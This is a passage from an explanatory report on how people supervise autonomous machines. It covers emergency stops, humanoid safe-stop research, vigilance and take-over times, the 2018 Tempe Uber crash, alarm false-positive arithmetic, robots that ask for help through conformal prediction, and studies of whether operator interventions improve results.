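At this speed, a remote supervisor can prevent a collision only if the danger is apparent at least 81 metres ahead, or about seven seconds before impact. Many dangers in a mine are apparent that early, such as a washed-out road, a truck heading for a closed area, or a pickup that has entered through the wrong gate half a kilometre away. When a person steps out from behind a parked grader, the on-board system has to respond because the supervisor cannot do so in time. If the person appears less than 36 metres ahead, the system can only reduce the speed of impact. Driving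 more slowly helps in both cases. At about 22 kilometres per hour, a truck can stop within 36 metres even after the full 4.5-second delay.

A stop command sent in time may still fail to reach the machine. The heartbeat signal largely solves this problem but causes some false stops.

The machine may also keep moving after it receives the order, for instance because its software has frozen or a switch has stuck. If cutting the power is enough to stop the machine safely, engineers have a very reliable remedy. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite a reference design by their employer, Siemens, in which an emergency stop opens two contactors (heavy electrical switches). Either can cut the power alone, and the controller monitors both. Siemens calculates 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours for the pair, or one in about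 79,000 years of operation. For the whole chain from button to contactors, the figure is one in about 15,500 years. These rates are calculated from component data and standard formulas rather than from observed failures, but few other parts of a machine have rates nearly as low.

Several machines can still cause harm after they stop, unlike a welding arm in an empty cell, and improving the stop button cannot remove that danger.

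### When standing still is dangerous

A driverless taxi that has stopped can still endanger a patient if it blocks an ambulance, because the patient may die waiting. In cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 per cent with each minute without defibrillation. In July 2026 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, announced that it had identified "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes the regulator's letter to developers, which describes vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters.

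Driving software is especially likely to stop at emergency scenes because it handles smoke, flares and people waving vehicles through badly. The same cautious response can affect a whole fleet at once, as it did during a blackout in San Francisco. In such cases, the car reaches a safe state when it is parked out of the way, such as around the corner. Either the car must be able to drive there itself, or a remote worker or firefighter must be able to move it.

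Regulators have started to penalise robotaxi companies when their vehicles stop in the wrong place. California will fine companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The fine can encourage companies to retrieve stranded cars, but it does little about the most urgent cases, because 30 minutes is far too long for a patient in cardiac arrest. Texas will require licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*).

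Cutting the power to a robot arm that has pinned someone against a table makes its brakes close, so the arm stays where it is and keeps pressing. The arm needs to move away, and perhaps only one direction will free the person. The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to trigger "certain safeguard movements" where necessary, such as backing off a few centimetres. The manufacturer's instructions must also describe how to rescue people immediately and gently. On some arms a bystander can release the brakes and push the arm away by hand, but a heavy arm may then sink onto the person underneath.

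Grippers show why one automatic response cannot suit every case. The regulation forbids a machine to drop what it is holding when the power fails, so a gripper that carries engine blocks overhead should stay closed without power. If the same gripper has closed on a hand, it should open. The gripper cannot detect the difference without a sensor, and a remote supervisor might not see it either if the arm blocks the camera's view. Designers therefore need to keep people's hands out of such grippers and give anyone nearby a way to open them.

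### Robots that fall when the power is cut

A walking robot needs power to stay upright. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that abruptly cutting motor power makes Spot drop, and encourages users to choose a stop in which the robot halts and sits down before cutting power. This is effectively a category 1 stop. It works well for a low robot on four legs, but a humanoid has further to fall and, mid-step, has only one foot on the ground.

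Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap". Conventional safety engineering assumes that a machine without power is safe and will stay safe without energy or computation. A humanoid's safe state is standing still in balance, which requires a working battery, sensors and balancing software. The two contactors rarely fail, but they can't keep it balanced. Software has to do that, and nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously.

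The Siemens team built a small work cell to test how much they could do with certified parts. A Unitree G1 humanoid moved cubes in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. When someone broke the beams, a safety controller sent a stop message by radio, and the robot came to a balanced stand. Detecting the person and processing the signal took at most about 60 milliseconds, and the message usually took another 30 to 39 milliseconds. The robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. A robot in mid-step has to put its foot down first, and one that brakes too hard may topple.

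Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, assuming the usual radio delay. But the system allowed a delay of up to 192 milliseconds before it treated the link as lost. With that delay, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers two metres. In a cell this small, the person could reach the robot before it stopped.

The team also deliberately broke the link in four ways, for instance by switching off the radio access point, and ran each test three times. The robot came to a stable stand in all twelve trials, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of staying upright in all twelve. The team has yet to test the robot's stopping distance at different speeds.

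Sun and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Siemens cell, studied which moments in a task allow a safe stop. They recorded a G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They replayed the recorded moments in a simulator, triggered the stop from each, and checked whether the robot reached its standing pose without falling or hitting anything. The stop failed in about 35 per cent of the moments sampled evenly from the real robot's runs. Most failures in their simulations were collisions in which the legs stayed still but the arms struck something nearby while returning to their resting position. The stopping program took no account of the robot's surroundings, so a better one could probably avoid many of these failures.

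A neural network trained on these results predicted whether a stop would succeed, so that the robot could stop while it could still do so safely. On five new runs of the real robot, the network detected 94 per cent of the unsafe moments but raised false alarms in 30 per cent of the safe ones. In simulation, it detected 89 per cent of unsafe moments under normal conditions but only 75 per cent on a floor with much more grip, where the robot tended to trip over its own feet as it braked.

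A stricter setting caught over 99 per cent of unsafe moments in simulation but also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of safe moments. Sun and colleagues argue that this setting satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, a grade on an industrial scale of safety reliability. Ding and colleagues later wrote, more convincingly, that a monitor of this kind cannot by itself support certification. A SIL grade covers dangerous failures of the entire safety function, including its hardware, and the network's accuracy on simulated moments of one task doesn't account for most of these failures.

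If the robot cannot stop safely, it can at least fall less violently. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes a robot that attempts a stop only if two separate estimates both indicate that it can succeed. Otherwise it switches to a damped fall, in which the joints resist and slow the movement. The fall could still hurt someone nearby, so people would have to stay farther away than the robot can reach as it falls.

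No published standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) yet defines a safe stop for balancing robots. According to an earlier proposal on the website of the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. ISO is now drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

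Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a company in the working group. Publication is therefore unlikely before mid-2028. By mid-2026 the text had reached the committee-draft stage, at which national experts comment on it. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and a second part will cover fitting the robots into particular applications. The drafters also need agreed ways to measure what the standard requires. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* reports that an IEEE study group on humanoids has called for new test methods for stability and falling.

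## How a supervisor learns that something is wrong

Some supervisors learn that something is wrong by watching the machine continuously, as test drivers in experimental cars must. Others do other work until an alarm alerts them, and the European Union's phrase "non permanent surveillance" seems to be based on this arrangement. The machine's software can also send a request when it cannot determine what to do, which is how Waymo's remote assistants get their work.

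Engineers define in advance the conditions that trigger an alarm, such as a pickup entering a closed road. A request for a decision usually depends on the software's confidence estimate. A mine controller may use all three arrangements in one shift, watching the map, answering alarms and releasing trucks that have stopped to wait for a decision.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more and more submarines as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Mackworth built a simulated display, the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved round a dial in equal steps and observers had to report an occasional double step. Their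 accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Shorter sessions, breaks and feedback helped, as did amphetamines for a while.

Later experiments found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

Observers who miss more signals may have become worse at telling signals from background, or more reluctant to report them. Researchers can separate these explanations by also counting false reports. If observers report fewer real signals and make fewer false reports, they are probably demanding stronger evidence before they speak up. Many vigilance studies found this pattern, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare the signals are. A supervisor late in a shift may therefore see a truck drift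 towards the edge of the road and decide that it is probably nothing. Observers seem to become worse at telling signals from background mainly in very demanding tasks, for instance when the signals are faint and the display changes fast.

People also detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so a supervisor is more likely to miss a given failure in a truck that fails once a month than in one that fails every hour.

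This decline does not always occur, however. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, published an experiment in which 48 men watched 4, 8 or 16 radar targets for two hours, with ten signals in each half hour. Reactions slowed over time only in the group with 16 targets. In other experiments, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

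Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied the wartime findings to factories and aircraft. She concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it, so monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". This goes further than Mackworth's results, since his observers still caught most of the signals after two hours. Catching most signals is still not good enough when each one is a person on a haul road.

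Her other arguments do not depend on tiredness. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer uses more data and works faster than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

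Bainbridge also pointed out that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator suddenly called by an alarm has had no such preparation and must act on very little information. The operator's manual skills will also have faded from lack of use, and a plant that is behaving abnormally takes more skill than usual to control.

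### Losing track of the situation

These operators lack what researchers call situation awareness. The American engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which is the usual one, is perceiving what is around you, understanding it, and being able to predict what will happen next. People who lose it because a machine is doing the work are "out of the loop".

Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Their five levels of automation, as listed by MITRE, ran from none to full, much like a short version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. When the expert system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide for themselves. Those who had kept some part in the decisions coped better than those who had only watched.

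Because experiments of this kind often disagree, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Few of the 18 reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results too, and measured how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, −1 that it always went with a lower one, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

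| Result | Average score |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |

With more automation, routine work was better but recovery was worse when the automation failed. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The contrast was much sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses or carries out the action. The score for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments measured this. Endsley and Kaber reported a similar result from an earlier experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. People gained most when the machine carried out the task for them, but they recovered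 worse from a failure if they had taken no part in carrying it out, as is the case for supervisors of autonomous machines.

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simulated tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex workplaces, doubt that such results can predict how people perform in reasonably complex systems. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when automation was on, while others did not. The laboratory evidence is a good reason to expect trouble after a failure, but it can't reliably predict how much.

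### How long people take to step in

The best measurements of how fast people return to a task come from cars that drive themselves until the driver has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average take-over times from 129 studies. Each time ran from the request to take over, or from the dangerous event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

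Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device or other visual task, when they had already experienced a take-over in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Comparisons within studies, patterns across studies, and a statistical model that used both gave the same four factors. Age made no consistent difference.

Drivers' response times vary widely. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, a display counted down from 60 seconds, and drivers took over after 19.8 seconds. An earlier review of 25 studies found a mean of about 3 seconds. Part of this variation reflects how much time drivers believed they had. Liang (2025) restates a related finding that drivers with more time take over later but perform better.

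Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that average response times are a poor guide to safety, because collisions happen to the unusually slow drivers. Conditions with a slow average also had more variation between drivers. Drivers have only begun to regain control when they touch the controls. Schwarz cites data suggesting that they may need around 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to steady it completely.

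A remote supervisor's job is easier than a driver's in one respect, because pressing a stop button takes less skill than steering a moving car. But a driver already knows which car is in trouble and can see the road by looking up. A supervisor with 20 machines first has to find the one in trouble, and the picture from that machine arrives late.

All these times also depend on something prompting the person to act. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues found that drivers responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but often did not react at all when the automation failed while the car was moving slowly.

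### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

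| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
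| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency; holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour, or 63 kilometres per hour, when it hit her.

The software never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crosswalk, although other Uber operators had encountered people doing this.

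The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had about two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The average in the earlier take-over review was three seconds, but people who are already watching the road usually react faster. The investigators' conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have avoided the crash or made it less severe seems about right.

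The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means watching an automatic system too little because it seldom fails.

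Complacency may not be the right word for someone who put her phone in place before the trip began. Her behaviour has little in common with that of Mackworth's observers, who were trying to concentrate. But a deliberate choice not to watch can come from complacency. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and an operator who has repeatedly seen a car handle the same road may decide that it does not need watching.

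Uber had also left few safeguards in case the operator failed. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the in-car cameras. Engineers had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly to keep its radar from interfering with Uber's. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

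After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that alerts operators when they look away from the road for several seconds and reports it to their supervisor.

### Why most alarms are false

Uber's engineers deliberately included the one-second delay at Tempe. They worried that the software would brake violently for emergencies that did not exist, so they gave it one second to check and the operator the same second to take over. They did not program it to alert the operator during that second.

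An alarm is right when it sounds during danger (a hit) or stays silent when there is none. It is wrong when it stays silent during danger (a miss) or sounds when there is none (a false alarm). Suppose a supervisor looks after 20 machines, and a detector checks each one every minute through a ten-hour shift. Over ten shifts, the detector makes 120,000 checks. If one check in 2,000 coincides with real danger, there are 60 dangerous moments to find.

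A detector that catches 95 per cent of them and gives a false alarm in only 1 per cent of the harmless checks sounds very good. It finds 57 of the 60. But 1 per cent of nearly 120,000 harmless checks is about 1,200 false alarms, so only one alarm in 22 is genuine. In general, if *p* is the share of checks with real danger, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of genuine alarms = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

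When danger is rare (*p* is tiny), false alarms outnumber genuine ones even if *f* is small. For half the alarms here to be genuine, the detector could give only about one false alarm in 2,100 harmless checks.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by setting the detector to trigger only on stronger evidence. The table shows the effect on the same detector under the standard bell-curve model of signal detection.

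| Setting | Dangers found | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 57 | 3 | 1,200 | 5% |
| Medium | 49 | 11 | 120 | 29% |
| Strict | 36 | 24 | 12 | 75% |

At the sensitive setting, the supervisor gets about 120 false alarms a shift, which take about an hour to check if each takes 30 seconds. After a few days, the supervisor may well start dismissing alarms after a glance, including genuine ones. The strict setting makes alarms believable, but it leaves 24 dangerous moments unreported.

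A better solution is to add a different source of information, such as a second sensor that works on another principle. If the second sensor is as good as the first and its errors are independent, an alarm that sounds only when both sensors detect a danger will catch about 54 of the 60 dangers, with only about 12 false alarms. Real sensors' errors are rarely this independent, because dust or heavy rain can affect several sensors at once.

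Improving the machine makes its alarms less believable. If the manufacturer halves the number of dangerous moments but leaves the detector unchanged, the number of real alarms falls by half while the number of false alarms stays the same, so a larger share of the alarms are false.

Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system itself stops working, since the operator has learned to rely on it. A heartbeat signal can reveal a dead connection, but not a camera that has slipped and now points at the sky. She also noted that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it. A truck with a slowly leaking tyre may stay on course by steering slightly to one side, and nobody learns of the leak until the steering can no longer compensate. An alarm on the truck's position would not sound before then, so the designer also needs an alarm on the size of the steering correction.

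When a real failure sets off dozens of alarms at once, the supervisor needs to know which one matters and where to look. Recent experiments have tried conveying this through sound and touch. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), 16 people operated a robot remotely, and a warning sound alerted them when an indicator of a problem, such as radiation or laser noise, rose.

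In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated driverless car and drone. In each trial, the vehicle travelled for about ten seconds before up to three others converged on it. A vest vibrated on the front or back of the body to signal the direction of the danger. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest, with or without the screens on, than with screens alone, and reported no extra workload. They found the drone harder to monitor than the car, since dangers could approach it from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions around the car.

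These results are promising for alarm design, but they concern how aware people felt. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which this rating method tracked people's confidence more closely than their actual knowledge. The trial also doesn't show whether the vest would still help a supervisor four hours into a quiet shift, because the danger arrived within seconds.

### How a robot can decide when to ask

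A machine can request help from its supervisor before anything has gone wrong. It is hard to make it do this often enough to be safe without requesting help with everything. A simple rule, such as requesting help whenever the software's confidence falls below 80 per cent, is unreliable on its own because software that reports 80 per cent confidence may be right only half the time.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. KnowNo uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to check the model's confidence against examples with known answers. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

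1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the order, and writes four possible next actions. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score. Suppose it gives the plastic bowl 0.62, the metal bowl 0.30, and the other options 0.08 together.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a certain threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who chooses.

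Everything depends on the threshold, which comes from a set of practice cases. Suppose there are nine, and a person has marked the correct action in each. The model's confidence in the correct action, from highest to lowest, was

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.20.

If the user wants the robot to succeed at least 80 per cent of the time, the method calculates (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8 and uses the eighth score, 0.45, as the threshold. Only the plastic bowl reaches it, so the robot goes ahead without asking. If the user wants 90 per cent, the method uses the ninth score, 0.20. Both bowls reach it, so the robot asks which one to use.

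If a new case comes from the same mix of situations as the nine practice cases, the model's confidence in the correct action is equally likely to take any place from first to tenth when ranked with the nine practice scores. A score in any of the top eight places is above 0.45, so the correct action survives step 3 at least 80 per cent of the time. If several options survive, the person picks the right one. The 80 per cent figure holds even if the confidence scores are badly wrong, because a model that often gives correct actions low scores will get a lower threshold and request help more often.

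With nine cases, an unlucky selection could produce a threshold much too high. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99 per cent of such selections. Labelling the cases for single decisions took about an hour and a half. For tasks with several steps, they scored the whole task by the lowest confidence at any step, so that the guarantee covers the complete sequence.

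In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it had been given. Over 50 trials it completed 74 per cent of the tasks, against a target of 75 per cent and compared with 38 per cent without help. It asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials, which is probably too often for a factory to call it autonomous. A simpler method with the same planning success asked at 72 per cent of steps. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and the robot used a 2023 language model, so a current robot should ask far less often on routine work.

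The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same mix as the practice cases, that the language model receives a correct description, that the robot can carry out the action it chooses, and that the person answers correctly. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87 per cent of trials, against a target of 85 per cent, but problems in carrying out the plans meant that it completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. The robot asked for help in 67 per cent of trials, so a person who gave one wrong answer in 20 could lower the completion rate by up to another three percentage points.

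### Machines that are confident and wrong

The most serious objection to relying on requests is that a machine will not send one when it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. Suppose the kitchen robot's camera misidentifies the metal bowl as plastic. The language model then receives a description of a plastic bowl on the counter and scores "put it in the microwave" at 0.97, and the robot starts the microwave. Driverless taxis have driven into closed road works. If their software classified the closed lane as open, nothing would have triggered a request.

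Calibration addresses part of this objection. If a model is often confident and wrong in the practice cases, KnowNo compensates by lowering the threshold. Ren and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5, an older model that favoured the last options on the list regardless of their content. The method still reached its target, but it requested help in 86 per cent of cases.

However, the guarantee applies to the average across all cases. A robot with an 85 per cent success target may fail in 15 per cent of cases, and these may include the most dangerous ones. If metal bowls appeared in 5 per cent of orders and the robot microwaved every one, it could still meet its target. Users can calibrate separately for dangerous situations, but they need enough examples of each, and these are scarce because such situations are rare.

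Requests can also be triggered by something other than confidence. *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-based Control* (Chiou, 2017) describes a controller that compares a robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that a near-ideal planner would expect. If the smoothed difference grows too large, the controller switches between autonomous operation and piloting. This can reveal that a robot is stuck even if its navigation software detects no problem. It would not have helped in Tempe, because the car was progressing normally until it hit the pedestrian.

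The Tempe data contained another usable sign. The software changed its classification of the object several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. An alert based on those changes would have given the operator nearly three seconds, which is little time for someone looking at a phone but far more than 0.2 seconds. It would also sound for many bushes, signs and parked bicycles that the software has trouble classifying, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

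Engineers can also list situations in which the machine must always ask the supervisor, however confident it is. This works for situations that someone anticipated, provided the software recognises them.

For the remaining errors, a company can have people review a random sample of the decisions the machine made without asking. This measures how often those decisions are wrong, although it does not prevent the first accident. The samples have to be large. If reviewers check 300 decisions and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 decisions and find no mistakes.

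## Whether human interventions improve the result

An intervention is effective if it leads to a better result than the machine would have reached alone. A supervisor may notice a problem and send an order in time without improving the result, because the order may be wrong or the machine may have been about to solve the problem itself. Nobody can observe both results in the same run, so researchers have to estimate the missing one by repeating the run without a supervisor or by simulating it.

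### Rescues and disruptions

The number of interventions does not measure their effect. A mine controller who intervenes 45 times in a month in the operation of autonomous trucks may have prevented accidents or caused needless delays. If the number falls to 20 the next month, the trucks may have improved, or the controller may have stopped paying attention.

Comparing runs that had an intervention with runs that had none is also misleading. Supervisors mostly step in when a machine is already in trouble, so those runs would tend to end worse even if every intervention helped. Crediting the supervisor with every recovery that follows an intervention overstates the benefit, because some machines would have recovered anyway.

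Suppose a machine makes 1,000 runs and gets into trouble in 20 of them. Its supervisor rescues 16 of the 20 but also disrupts 3 per cent of the other 980, for instance by stopping the machine for a harmless shadow. The supervisor has then made about 29 runs worse and 16 better. Supervision improves the overall result only if the average rescue does more than about 1.8 times as much good as the average disruption does harm (29.4 divided by 16).

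A supervisor is well worth having if a rescue prevents a collision and a disruption causes a minute's delay, but the machine does better alone if a rescue saves ten minutes and a disruption wastes ten. Some disruptions are themselves dangerous, such as needlessly stopping a taxi in a fast lane.

More generally, let *p* be the share of runs in trouble, *r* the share of these that the supervisor rescues, and *d* the share of sound runs that the supervisor disrupts. Supervision pays when

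value of a rescue / cost of a disruption > d(1 − p) / (rp).

The threshold rises as the machine improves. If only five runs in 1,000 get into trouble and the supervisor behaves as before, there are four rescues and about 30 disruptions, so a rescue has to be worth about 7.5 disruptions. In practice the supervisor's behaviour will also change. People miss a larger share of rare signals, which lowers *r*, but they may also learn to leave a reliable machine alone, which lowers *d*.

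The threshold rises further if some machines would have recovered by themselves. If six of the original 16 rescued runs would have ended well anyway, which the log of interventions would not show, the supervisor achieved only ten real rescues, and each has to be worth about 2.9 disruptions.

### Twenty-seven people and four tunnels

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025) estimated the missing result by simulation. The team, from the Australian science agency CSIRO and Monash University, asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four unknown tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had moderate experience of robotics or artificial intelligence, and five were experienced.

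The researchers designed each tunnel to cause a particular failure. The robot got stuck in a narrow passage in one, at a dead end in another, and near an obstacle on a slope in a third. In the remaining tunnel, scenario 3 in the study, it failed to enter an unexplored branch. Every participant saw the same recording of the robot and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, which ended the simulation. The researchers later continued it from each waypoint and compared the area the robot covered with the area it covered alone.

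Novices intervened earlier than the others, usually at an obvious sign such as the robot standing still. More experienced participants gave the robot longer to free itself, placed their waypoints more consistently, and pointed it away from the trouble spot. In the tunnel with the narrow passage, the less experienced participants tended to send the robot into the passage.

The robot covered more ground with help from the experienced and intermediate groups than alone. Help from novices made no measurable difference on average, and some of their waypoints reduced coverage. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, slightly above the experienced group's 6.8 and far above the intermediate group's 4.2. Only 19 people answered the confidence question, but the ratings suggest that a company cannot identify good supervisors by asking how confident they are.

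In scenario 3, the robot did better alone. It had no serious difficulty until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Few participants noticed this mistake and corrected it. The others had probably used their only waypoint earlier, when the robot did not need help.

That scenario was the closest the experiment came to a run without a failure. Because every tunnel contained a planned failure and participants knew that their job was to help, the study provides evidence mainly about rescues, not about how often a supervisor would disrupt a machine that works properly all day. Participants also could not correct a bad waypoint with another one, as a real supervisor usually could.

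The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Twenty-seven people each intervened in four tunnels, giving 108 interventions across 12 combinations of tunnel and expertise. The test of timing has 96 residual degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating random variation), which is 108 minus 12 and would be correct if the interventions were unrelated. But a cautious person is likely to be cautious in all four tunnels. A test that allowed for this would compare the expertise groups with only 24 degrees of freedom, which is 27 people minus three groups.

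The coverage results have the same problem and two more. Their degrees of freedom imply that the researchers ran the robot alone only once in each tunnel, so an unusually good or bad run would affect every comparison with it. The probability of the differences between groups arising by chance was about four in 100 in the overall test but less than one in 1,000 in follow-up tests between pairs of groups, and the same data could hardly produce both figures. The study also had only five experienced participants. Its results make it plausible that expertise matters, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

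### Search robots with and without an operator

Real robots also fall into ditches and get caught in fences. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes twelve half-hour missions at a CSIRO site in Brisbane. In each mission, three or four robots searched for 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. An expert operator could direct or steer the robots in six missions. In the other six, the robots explored the same courses alone and the operator only confirmed what they found. Safety observers with emergency stops followed the robots in all twelve missions.

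| Missions | Course | Objects found with operator | Objects found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 |

The teams with an operator found 90 of 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues report that the robots alone found 81, although their mission records add up to 79. The higher figure apparently includes two objects that the operator reviewed after time ran out.

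Most of the difference comes from Missions 5 and 6. In Mission 6, an added obstacle left a narrow gap, and the robots failed to explore the area beyond it. An operator who watched thought a couple of waypoints would probably have got them going again. But in Mission 8, unaided robots searched the same course and found 14 objects, seven more than in Mission 6. Missions 5 and 6 also differed by seven objects, so supervision may not explain the difference between them. In the other five pairs, the teams with an operator found 76 objects and the robots alone found 72.

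Teams with an operator also covered about 11 per cent more ground. They needed two emergency stops and the others needed three, but these numbers are too small to compare. However, the operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a robot's find, or 1 minute 8 seconds when they had nothing else to do. In a real rescue, that delay could matter to an injured person.

Only two operators took part, each with about 100 hours of experience, so the results don't show how novices would perform. Because the mission with an operator always came first, the operators already knew the course when they reviewed the robots' finds in the unaided mission. They also steered the robots for about two minutes per mission on average, so the comparison measures the combined effect of supervision and some piloting.

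In interviews, operators described interventions that helped and others that did harm. One operator watched an unaided robot walk into a grassy area and fall, and thought moving it away might have prevented the fall. Another recalled a cave mission in which operators who distrusted the software took control and rolled robots over, damaging them. After watching the unaided missions, the operators said they would intervene less, and one said the lesson was to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason".

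An older study of more than 100 novices, *I call shotgun!*, had a similar result. It compared a robot that supported a human driver with a person who supported a self-driving robot in a real search task. The results were best when the robot drove and the person concentrated on the search, giving the robot only occasional directions.

### When help comes at the right moment

Some of the CSIRO and Monash researchers have since tried to make robots request help only when it is likely to be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) consider a request useful only if the robot is unlikely to make progress alone and a person is likely to improve the situation. They trained a program on simulated missions to estimate both likelihoods and decide when to send an alert.

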